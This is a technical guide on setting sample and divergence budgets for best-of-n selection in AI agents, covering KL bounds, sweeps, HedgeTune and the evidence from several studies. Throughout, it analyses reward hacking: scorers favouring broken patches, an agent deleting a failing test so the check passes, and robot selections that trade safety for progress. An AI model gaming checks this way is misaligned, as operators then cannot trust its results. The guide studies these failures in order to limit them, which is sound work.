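# How to set sample and divergence budgets for a deployed AI agent

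## What does a sample or divergence budget limit?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The system draws n candidates from the model, an automatic scorer rates each one, and the system keeps the one rated highest. The candidates may be chat answers, mathematical proofs or the actions of an agent, a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools and editing files. Drawing more candidates takes more computation, and because every scorer makes mistakes, it also gives the scorer more chances to make one that matters. A sample budget is the largest number of candidates the system may draw for one decision. A divergence budget limits how far the selected behaviour may move from what the model ordinarily does. The person who has to choose these limits is often an operator, meaning a business or developer who configures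 an agent built on someone else's model.

A coding agent can try to fix a reported bug by making 16 separate attempts and submitting the patch its scorer rates highest. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested this procedure on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. For scoring, one model explored the code and wrote a weighted checklist of what a good fix should do and what it should leave alone. Another model marked every patch against the checklist without running any code, and each patch's rating was the weighted share of items it satisfied. Tests hidden from both the agent and the scorer then determined whether the submitted patch worked.

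The patches came from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A patch picked at random from the 16 passed the hidden tests 22.6% of the time, while the top-rated patch passed 40.6% of the time, a gain of 18 points. A perfect scorer would have reached 51.4%, the share of problems on which at least one of the 16 patches passed. On about 11% of the problems, then, the scorer gave its top rating to a broken patch when a working one was available. Selection also helped without checklists. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's code model reached 65.8% on the same benchmark when it picked among 16 patches using newly generated tests, compared with 53.9% without selection.

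The scorer here is the checklist and the model that applies it. Elsewhere it may be a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), a set of unit tests or a simulator. The scorer's rating is the proxy score, which only approximates what the operator wants. Held-out quality is quality according to a better check not used in the selection, in this case the hidden tests. A false positive is a wrong candidate that the scorer accepts. The reference policy is the model's ordinary behaviour before any selection, meaning the probability that it would write each possible patch if asked once.

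A gentler variant, soft best-of-n, also draws n candidates, but picks each with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always keeping the top one. Between two candidates whose scores differ by one point, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and over 99% of the time at λ = 5. At λ = 0 it picks at random, which is the same as drawing once, whatever n is. This notation follows *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, divides the score by λ instead, so a larger λ there means weaker selection.

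### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that all 16 patches are equally good and that their ratings differ only by noise. One still comes top, because its rating is too high. This is called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even when the estimates are unbiased, the option chosen for its high estimate turns out worse than estimated on average. For equal candidates and normally distributed noise, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected excess as 1.03 standard deviations for the best of 4 and 1.77 for the best of 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 log n) as a ceiling. The excess grows slowly with more candidates, reaching only about 3.24 standard deviations for the best of 1,000.

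Candidates differ in true quality, so a winning score reflects both merit and luck. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Hu and Tang measured the effect of luck in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions, four versions at a time, and keeps a version that scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the measured gain from the first accepted rewrites was too high by 9.1 percentage points on average. The overstatement fell to 3.2 points with 64 questions and 0.1 with 256. Their model implied 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3, which is close on average, though it was off by several points in individual settings. The number of candidates was four throughout, so the overstatement shrank because the scoring was less noisy.

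A proxy score can be inflated without real quality falling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, real quality keeps rising with the proxy score, but by less than the score suggests. Quality falls only if the errors are worse than this kind of noise. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, attribute the problem to errors at the tail of the model's responses, which are more likely to be sampled when n is large. The hacking threshold is the budget beyond which held-out quality falls while the proxy score still rises.

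### From a number of samples to a distance

To turn a sample count into a distance, compare how probable each output is with selection and without it. A likelihood-ratio cap of β means that no output may become more than β times likelier than under the reference policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build a method for controlling risk around such a cap. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average where the cap is a maximum:

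KL = average, over outputs of the selected behaviour, of log(probability with selection ÷ probability without it)

KL is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms, and a KL of zero means that selection has changed nothing. KL is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. A cap of β therefore also keeps KL at or below log β, but a small KL does not guarantee a useful cap.

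Best-of-n can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n. If an output has probability p under the reference policy, the chance that it appears among the n draws is at most n × p, and the system can return only an output it has drawn. This is true however the system chooses among the draws, so the cap also holds for soft best-of-n.

Rare outputs with very high scores come close to this limit. Suppose one attempt in a thousand deletes the failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the scorer rates deleting the test above everything else. Best-of-16 would then submit a deletion 1.6% of the time, nearly 16 times as often as a single attempt would.

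The KL bound takes a little more work. Line up all possible outputs on a segment from 0 to 1, from the lowest-rated to the highest, and give each a stretch as long as its reference probability. Drawing one candidate amounts to picking a random point on the segment. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost. All n points lie to the left of a position v with probability vⁿ, so the rightmost has density n·vⁿ⁻¹ at v, where a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence between the two is the average of log(n·vⁿ⁻¹), or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log v). For the rightmost of n points the average of log v is −1/n, which leaves

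log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each actual output corresponds to a whole interval of points. Discarding a point's position within its interval cannot increase the KL divergence between the two behaviours, so the true KL is at most this figure.

| Candidates (n) | Likelihood-ratio cap | KL at most (nats) | Chance of returning a top-rated output that one draw yields 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
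| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The bound can be very loose. If the model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most make one of them certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the outputs are so long and varied that the same one rarely appears twice. That is probably true of sixteen patches for a substantial bug, but not of sixteen answers to a question about the capital of France.

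KL rises with the logarithm of n while the cap rises with n itself, so a budget in nats can look stricter than it is. Gao and colleagues used 60,000 samples in one experiment and reached only about 10 nats. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 adds less than 3 nats, but in the table it makes the bad output ten times as likely.

### What the numbers leave out

None of these figures depends on how good the scorer is. Raghavendra and colleagues used five scorers to choose from the same pools of 16 patches. The divergence ceiling was 1.84 nats for all five, but the share of solved problems ranged from 33.2% to 40.6%. A budget limits how far selection can shift the system's outputs toward those the scorer rates highly, whether or not those outputs are good.

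Equal KL also doesn't mean equal optimization pressure when the methods differ. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to earn higher ratings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve quality and to degrade it, and they concluded that KL should not be used to compare the two methods. Part of the reason is that KL includes changes to the model that affect neither the proxy score nor the real quality. An operator who finds 2 nats harmless for best-of-n therefore learns little about a fine-tuned model at 2 nats.

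Two ways of sampling from the same unchanged model can use the same number of draws on average but diverge from the model by different amounts. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a system that keeps drawing until a candidate clears a fixed score. If one candidate in 16 clears it, the system needs 16 draws on average and diverges from the model by log 16, or 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 also uses 16 draws but diverges by at most 1.84 nats.

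The more worrying gap is that a small KL divergence can hide a large change in a specific behaviour. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million attempts, and an optimised policy produces it once in a hundred but otherwise behaves the same, the exploit has become 10,000 times likelier, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. Best-of-2 can have a KL divergence more than twice as large (0.19 nats) but at most doubles the exploit's frequency. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the related point that an exploit may already be close to the model's ordinary behaviour, in which case optimisation can find it without changing the policy much.

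Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a strong version of this for an idealised case. Their reference policy learns by imitating trusted humans. In an unprecedented situation, such a learner has to leave some probability on simple behaviours that the humans would never have chosen, because its examples do not rule them out. An optimiser can amplify that leftover probability. The KL it needs for near-maximal reward depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe things like the goal and the new situation, and collecting more examples barely raises it. The theorem assumes a far more capable optimiser than a scorer choosing among 16 patches, but it is still a reason to prefer the likelihood-ratio cap where the fear is a rare disaster. The cap directly limits the disaster's probability to n times its probability under the reference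 policy, which is reassuring only if that original probability was tiny.

### Selection at every step

So far the scorer has seen only finished attempts, but many agents select among actions during a run. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a coding agent that ranks candidate actions before it executes one. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The environment's responses to given actions are equally likely with or without selection, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio for the run is therefore the product of the ratios for each step's selection, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. For m steps of best-of-n, the cap on the likelihood ratio is n to the power m, and the KL bound is m times the one-step bound, as Beirami and colleagues prove for text generated in blocks.

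An agent that takes 30 steps and chooses the best of 4 actions at each draws 120 actions, the same number as in four complete attempts. Choosing among four complete attempts allows a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats, with a cap of 4, while choosing at every step allows up to 19 nats, with a cap of about 10¹⁸. The agent would have to choose among about 530 million complete attempts to get the same KL allowance as choosing at every step.

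This is also why selecting at each step works so well. It searches an enormous number of possible runs with the compute needed for a few, but the same search can also find runs that the scorer wrongly rates highly. The divergence totals are upper bounds, and they are loose wherever the model would nearly always take the same action. But to guarantee that a 30-step run stays within the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, an operator could use best-of-2 on at most nine of the steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* runs its full comparison only at steps whose scores suggest a need for it. It does this to save compute, but skipping steps also limits the accumulated divergence.

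### Candidates, tokens and distance

Product settings and research papers use the word "budget" for different kinds of limits. Raghavendra and colleagues allowed Qwen3-32B 16 attempts per problem, with at most 30 turns of interaction with the code in each attempt. The 16 attempts are a sample budget, while the 30-turn cap limits the work in each attempt, much like a cap on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Raising the turn cap to 60 would change how the model behaves on a single attempt, but it would not give the scorer more patches to choose from. Because that single-attempt behavior is the reference policy, every distance in nats would then be measured from a different policy.

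Scoring candidates can also use tokens. The 65.8% result in *CWM* required 40 generated tests per problem as well as the 16 patches. The tests add no candidates, but they may well make selection safer. Theoretical work tends not to distinguish the number of candidates from the amount of computation. Huang and colleagues, for example, measure computation by the number of candidates sampled and scored. But the bill also depends on the length of each attempt, so 16 long attempts can cost as much as 64 short ones.

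The number of samples does not determine how far behaviour shifts. Sixteen candidates under soft best-of-n with λ near zero use as much compute as sixteen under ordinary best-of-n but barely change behaviour. Wahi makes a similar distinction for prompts, where limiting the number of edited words does not limit the change in behaviour, because one added line can transform what a model does while a long addition may change little. A cap on tokens or turns limits spending, but it limits the scorer's influence only to the extent that it restricts how many candidates the system can compare.

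Any procedure for setting a budget needs a parameter the operator can adjust, a measure of real quality and a rule for stopping. The parameter can be n, λ or β. The proxy score cannot serve as the measure, because the winner's expected proxy score never falls as n grows. Quality has to be measured with checks that played no part in the selection, and these are noisy too. When Hu and Tang set aside 64 fresh questions to estimate a system's true gain, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The stopping rule has to convert such measurements into a value for the parameter. According to Prinster and colleagues, this rule is usually missing. Users know what level of risk they would accept, but the available methods require a divergence limit or a penalty weight, so users find out by trial and error which setting gives that level of risk.

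## How can one find the point where the score and real quality part?

Trial and error works better when it is systematic. Before deployment, an operator can collect many candidates on tasks like the real ones, find out how good each candidate is, and calculate what best-of-n would have delivered at every n. This procedure, a sweep, has five steps:

1. For each task, draw one large pool of candidates from the model that will run in deployment, say 64 patches for each of 200 bugs.
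2. Rate every candidate with the scorer that will do the selecting.
3. Label every candidate with a better check, such as hidden tests or an expert's review.
4. For every n up to the pool size, estimate the average held-out quality of the candidates that best-of-n would pick.
5. Plot that curve, and beside it the average proxy score of the same picks.

The hacking threshold is the n at which the quality curve turns down, if it does so anywhere within the pool.

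### One pool for every n

For step 4, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) explains an estimator that uses every possible subset of n candidates from the pool at once. Its example comes from WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser. This estimator is better than repeatedly running best-of-n at each n and averaging the results, which uses up n candidates for every observation and doesn't reuse them at the next n.

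Rank the N candidates in a task's pool from the lowest-rated (rank 1) to the highest-rated (rank N). The candidate with rank i wins a subset when it belongs to the subset and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. It therefore wins this share of all the subsets of size n:

C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiply each candidate's label by its share, add up the results, and average over tasks. The answer is right on average, because any subset of the pool is as good a sample of n candidates as a fresh draw.

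Suppose that a pool holds six patches which, from lowest-rated to highest-rated, are broken, broken, working, working, working and broken.

| n | Subsets won by ranks 1 to 6 | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (of 6) | 50% |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (of 15) | 60% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 (of 20) | 50% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 10 (of 15) | 33% |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 (of 6) | 17% |
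| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (of 1) | 0% |

Six labels give the whole curve, which peaks at n = 2. Checklists and unit tests often give several candidates the same score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) assigns each tied candidate the average label of its group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

The estimates get noisier as n approaches the pool size N. The top-rated candidate is selected from a fraction n/N of the subsets of size n, so at n = N each task contributes a single label. For best-of-32 from a pool of 64, the three top-rated candidates account for 88% of the selections. The pool should therefore be several times larger than any n the operator is considering, and any further precision has to come from adding tasks. With 200 tasks and a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Comparisons between two values of n are usually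 more precise because both estimates use the same pools.

The scorer also has to receive candidates in the same format as in deployment. Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several formats. When the model was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline after that. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower by n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question doesn't fully explain it. The changed chat format may have been responsible.

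Many sweeps show no point where quality starts to fall as the number of responses, n, grows. Gui and colleagues also ran sweeps on public data for 13 reward models and five benchmarks, with 32 responses to each prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations had a clear peak followed by a decline. This was the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, where best-of-2 was best and best-of-32 was 5.9 points worse. Three other reward models did harm on MBPP+ at any n above 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. No reward model's top-scored answers were worse than average on any other benchmark. The risk is probably more serious for a coding agent than for a mathematics tutor, though these results don't cover budgets above 32.

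### Calculating the peak instead of plotting it

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses the same scored and labelled candidates to solve for the best setting directly. It first replaces each score with its percentile u, the share of the model's outputs that score lower. This loses nothing, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. With many tasks, the percentiles should be computed within each task's own pool, since best-of-n never compares patches for different bugs. Let q(u) be the average real quality of outputs at percentile u.

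Best-of-n returns an output at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the same density that led to the KL bound. Expected quality is therefore

f(n) = ∫ q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune treats n as a continuous number, differentiates, and looks for the n at which the slope is zero:

∫ q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n·ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n), which is the 87th percentile at n = 7, and positive above it. Raising n slightly shifts probability from outputs below that percentile to outputs above it. The slope is zero when the quality gained above the percentile offsets the quality lost below it. The algorithm replaces the integral with a sum over the labelled candidates, finds the root by a standard method such as bisection, and rounds n to a whole number.

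Take a scorer for which q(u) = u − 0.6u²⁰. Quality rises with the score up to the 88th percentile and then falls steeply, so that the very highest-rated output has a quality of 0.4, below the 0.47 of a random draw. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), which gives

f(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.6n/(n + 20).

| n | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

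The slope is zero where 1/(n + 1)² = 12/(n + 20)², at n = 6.7, and HedgeTune would return 7. The peak is flat, so any n from 4 to 11 gives a quality within 0.02 of the best, and an operator who chose 4 instead of 7 would generate three fewer candidates. With 200 tasks, the sweep would hardly show a difference between these settings, which is a good reason to choose the smallest n that is not clearly worse than the peak.

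For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune holds n fixed and solves for λ. Within one set of n candidates, a higher λ moves probability towards the higher percentiles. This helps if quality and percentile rise together among those candidates, weighted by their current selection probabilities. At the best λ, the covariance between quality and percentile under those probabilities is zero when averaged over many sets of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues omit this averaging in their main text but include it in their appendix derivation, which is the version to implement. If n is too small to overshoot the peak, there may be no such λ, and ordinary best-of-n is then the best available choice.

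Setting λ is harder than setting n, for two reasons. HedgeTune applies λ to percentiles, which run from 0 to 1, so the value it returns has a different effect on raw scores. Khalaf and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee of a threshold does not extend to soft best-of-n, where the simplest estimates were numerically unstable. In their small example, they tried 600 values of λ.

They also propose a third method, Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of candidates random. The system draws one candidate plus a further number taken from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the top-rated one. An output at percentile u then becomes (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u − 1)) times likelier than under the reference policy, and HedgeTune looks for the μ at which the average of

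q(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1))

is zero under the new behaviour. The attraction is theoretical. Among all policies with a given expected proxy score (measured in percentiles), Best-of-Poisson comes within about 0.007 nats of the one with the least KL divergence, and it has only one parameter to tune. Its likelihood-ratio cap is μ + 1, which is also the average number of draws. For a deployer the random count is a nuisance: with an average of 16 candidates, about 2% of decisions would use 25 or more.

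Khalaf and colleagues tested all three methods in two settings. In one, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model's ratings served as the true quality. The researchers made the proxy score match the true quality except at the top of the range, where they reversed it so that better summaries scored lower. Real quality rose and then fell as n grew, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. This is roughly as expected, since 92% of the summaries that best-of-50 picks come from the top 5%. The test shows that the calculation works on real text when researchers have built in the failure and have 60,000 labels for one prompt, conditions that no operator will have.

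The other setting is closer to practice. It used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each and treated ratings from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the measure of real quality. The proxies were 44-million-parameter scorers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairwise preference labels from AlpacaRM, either clean or with 25% noise. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak quality as best-of-n, then stayed almost level as n grew. Some scorers were so poor that real quality fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

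Khalaf and colleagues say that ordinary hyperparameter search can find a good setting in cases like this one, where the true quality may not be available as a formula or a score. Such a search tries a range of values and keeps the best, much as a sweep does, so the more realistic experiment is better evidence for measuring the curve than for solving an equation. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for confirming the settings they chose. They report further gains on mathematics and reasoning in the abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

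### Does the curve turn only once?

Solving for a zero slope is safe if the curve has only one turn. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, f(n) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem is false, and its breadth should arouse suspicion. It would apply to every bounded measure of quality, because adding a constant to every quality value can make them all non-negative and shifts the curve up without changing its shape.

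Let q(u) = u − 0.9u¹⁰ + 0.8u¹⁰⁰⁰. This function is bounded and never negative. Quality rises to about 0.71 at the 78th percentile, sinks to 0.14 at about the 99.5th, and shoots up to 0.9 at the very top. Expected quality is

f(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.9n/(n + 10) + 0.8n/(n + 1,000).

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

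The curve rises until n is about 4, falls until n is about 100, and then rises again. A corollary of the theorem is even less accurate here than the theorem itself. It predicts the curve's shape from the slope of q at the two ends. Both slopes are positive in this case, so it predicts that quality improves at every step.

The mistake is in one line of the proof. The slope of f is the average of q(u) × (1/n + ln u) under the best-of-n density. The second factor changes sign once as u increases, so the product does too. The proof then uses Samuel Karlin's result that if a function changes sign once, its average under densities of this kind changes sign at most once as n varies. But Karlin's result requires a fixed function, and this one contains n. Its sign change moves to higher u as n grows, so the result does not apply. The NeurIPS abstract still calls the rise and fall "an inevitable property"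 of best-of-n.

Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, that the best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than q does. To guarantee that the curve has a single peak, one therefore has to assume that real quality rises with the score to a single peak and then falls. One more candidate changes the outcome only when it beats the current winner, which moves the winning score up to a higher percentile. The chance that this move crosses a given percentile u is uⁿ × (1 − u), since the old winner must be below u and the new one above. The expected gain is therefore the sum of all the small rises and falls in q, each weighted by that chance. When n increases by one, each weight is multiplied by u, so the weights at low percentiles shrink fastest. If all the rises in q come before all the falls, the rises lose weight faster, and once the falls outweigh them, they continue to do so for every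 larger n. Under this assumption, an operator can stop at the first n where another candidate no longer helps.

Mixed workloads can break the assumption even when every task on its own satisfies it. The counterexample averages quality over two equal-sized groups of tasks. In one group, quality is 2u − 1.8u¹⁰, and a few candidates are enough. In the other, it is 1.6u¹⁰⁰⁰, which is close to zero unless u is very close to 1. This might describe hard problems where the model almost never succeeds but the scorer identifies the rare successes. Khalaf and colleagues themselves found scorers for which real quality fell or stayed flat at small and moderate n and then rose suddenly, a pattern they call "reward grokking".

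When the assumption fails, HedgeTune can return the worst setting instead of the best, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of a valley. In the counterexample, bisection between n = 1 and n = 64 correctly finds n = 4. Between 50 and 1,000, it finds a root near 98, where quality is 0.24, well below the 0.42 of a single draw. Between 1 and 1,000, it cannot start, because it needs slopes of opposite sign at the two ends and both are positive. A sweep uses the same candidates and labels, so it needs no extra data, and it shows every turn in the quality curve within the pool and how flat the peak is. The root-finder saves only a little computation, and an operator who uses it can easily check its answer against the plotted curve.

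### Labels run out where they matter most

The labels near the top of the ranking limit how accurate a sweep can be. The top 1% of outputs supplies 47% of the winners of best-of-64, so if an operator labels 1,000 outputs at random, nearly half of the estimate will depend on about ten labels.

Scoring a candidate usually takes much less effort than labelling it, so the operator can score every candidate first and then concentrate the labels on those most likely to be selected. In a pool of 64, the 16 highest-rated candidates account for 99.5% of the winners of best-of-16. They account for only 69% of the winners of best-of-4, so the operator also needs labels for a random selection of the lower-rated candidates, each representing several others. Labelling every patch in the example of 200 bugs would instead require 12,800 labels, which is easy with hidden tests but would take an expert more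 than 1,000 hours at five minutes each.

No choice of labels can show what happens to quality when n exceeds the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues show that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of outputs, their quality curves at n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% can therefore lower quality by at most 0.06 at n = 64 but by as much as 0.63 at n = 1,000. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve past the size of the pool. In the counterexample, quality recovers at larger n, but a pool of 64 would miss the recovery because its curve would end at a quality of 0.25. Missing a recovery is less worrying for a deployer, since the sweep would still lead to n = 4, which is a good setting for a small budget.

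### The better check is also a proxy

The studies behind these methods mostly avoid human labels. Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human judges because collecting human preferences was too expensive, and the work on HedgeTune uses AlpacaRM in the same way. OpenAI notes that even human preferences can fail to capture what people really care about and sets that problem aside, but a deployer has to deal with it. If the scorer and the better check both miss the same flaw, such as a patch that only special-cases the test inputs, the two curves will rise together and the sweep will show no threshold.

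*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm chose among up to 75 candidate movements every few steps. The scorer simulated each movement for five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and task progress. As a better check, the researchers rescored the chosen movements in an error-free simulator, using the same scoring rule. But that rule accepts a predicted safety violation if the progress is large enough. Even when the arm used the error-free scores to select movements, it violated a safety constraint in 4.5% of episodes, compared with 10.3% without selection. Using the error-free score to measure quality would have counted some of these unsafe choices as good.

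Khattar and colleagues therefore also recorded the outcomes of whole episodes, and they measured task completion separately from safety violations. Operators should likewise use a check that is as close as possible to the final outcome and plot a separate curve for each kind of harm, because a rise in completed tasks can hide a rise in violations. It also helps to have a person review some of the winners at the largest n, particularly those that pass both the scorer and the better check.

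### One number for unlike tasks

The best n can differ enormously from task to task. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a prompt for which correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores. The correct answers have the higher mean, but the scores of the wrong answers are more spread out. With few candidates the higher mean prevails. With many, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer, and the turn comes at roughly

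n = exp( (difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the threshold is about 7 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3 instead, it is about 260, so small differences between prompts can move the threshold from a handful of candidates to hundreds. The formula gives the point where the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one, which is not exactly where real quality peaks.

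An average over such tasks can rise while results on some of them get worse. Khattar and colleagues pooled 60 task variants and three kinds of deliberate scorer error. Increasing the number of candidates, n, from 1 to 75 raised the share of episodes that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, and violations fell slightly. But on a soda-handover task with noise in the predicted positions of objects, safe completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. Those figures come from ten episodes each, and the researchers picked the task because the effect was strong there. In a larger group, with 50 episodes at each n, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75.

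The sharpness of soft selection has the same problem. At 75 candidates, soft best-of-n outperformed ordinary best-of-n under all three kinds of scorer error, but by different amounts and at different sharpness settings. When the simulator made the arm respond too weakly, a sharpness of 16 worked best and raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the simulator made the arm respond too strongly, a sharpness of 8 raised it from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy positions, a sharpness of 2 raised it only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best on both safety and completion under every kind of error, and an operator would seldom know which kind the scorer was making in deployment.

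The remedy is to group tasks by features the system can recognise in advance, such as programming language, request type or input length, and plot a separate curve for each group. Each curve then rests on fewer tasks and is noisier, so only a few broad groups are practical. If the curves peak at different budgets and the system cannot tell the groups apart, the smallest of those budgets is the cautious choice.

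### Luck in the choice of n

The height of an estimated curve's peak is partly due to luck. An operator who uses a set of tasks to pick n and then measures the gain on the same tasks will tend to overstate the gain, for the same reason that a winning sample's score is too high.

*Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (Bae, August 2026) examined a related decision, how to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems. Three neural networks searched for short tours through 100 cities, and an optimiser divided the attempts among 50 such problems, giving more to those where extra attempts seemed to help. When Bae chose the division and measured its benefit on the same stored tours, the gain was between 2.2% and 2.6%. When Bae split each pool of tours, chose the division on one half and measured its benefit on the other, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Bae concluded that the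 gain measured in the usual way was due to luck.

In November 2026 Bae withdrew that conclusion. The original analysis had estimated each curve by averaging random reorderings of the pool, and the optimiser had exploited the noise in those averages. Exact curves, which account for every possible ordering as OpenAI's estimator does, put the true gain between 1.1% and 1.6%. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) reports that, for one of the three networks, reusing the same tours had given a gain of 2.57%, splitting the pools 0.17%, and the exact calculation 1.12%. Reuse had exaggerated the gain, and splitting had hidden most of it because the curve for half a pool differs from the curve for the whole pool.

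Much of this carries over to choosing n for a language model. The exact estimator is better than random reshuffling and no harder to compute. Any data the operator holds back should be whole tasks, with each task's pool kept intact. But exact curves remove less of the luck for a language model than they did for Bae. The stored pools in the correction contained all 800 tours that the standard procedure produces for a problem, so there was nothing left to sample. Sixty-four patches are only a sample of what a model might write, and 200 bugs are only a sample of those it will meet. But luck affects the choice of one n for all tasks much less than it affects the choice of a separate number for each of 50 problems.

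Gui and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind on held-out data. On one half of each benchmark, they checked whether the four top-rated responses out of 32 were worse than average. If so, they used that half to choose a cap on n and measured its effect on the other half. They then swapped the halves. Across all 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model, capping gained 0.85 points over always using best-of-32. Nearly all of that came from six combinations, all on MBPP+, where the average gain was 9.2 points. A more elaborate method, a rank-based version of soft best-of-n, gained the same 9.2 points there. The other combinations mostly stayed at 32, the largest n the data could test.

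## How can a labelled pilot choose the number of attempts?

A sweep can't test more attempts than its pool contains, and an operator who could vary the model, the checking and the strictness would need a separate curve for every combination. If the checker only accepts or rejects each candidate, as unit tests do, or a model judge asked whether an answer is right, the operator can instead estimate a few error rates from a labelled pilot and calculate the rest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) turns this idea into a planning method called SPLIT.

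### The arithmetic of accept and reject

Suppose the system draws N candidates and submits one at random from those the checker accepts. If the checker rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let s be the probability that the checker accepts a given candidate, and a the probability that the candidate is both correct and accepted.

The checker accepts at least one of the N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Picking an accepted candidate at random is the same as shuffling all N and taking the first one that the checker accepts. Wherever in the order that candidate appears, it is correct with probability a/s. So

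success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Suppose a model gets 30% of its attempts right, and a checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. The probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted is a = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it is accepted, right or wrong, is s = 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

| N | At least one candidate is correct | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission |
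|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 12% | 44% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 20% | 4% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 21% | 0.1% |

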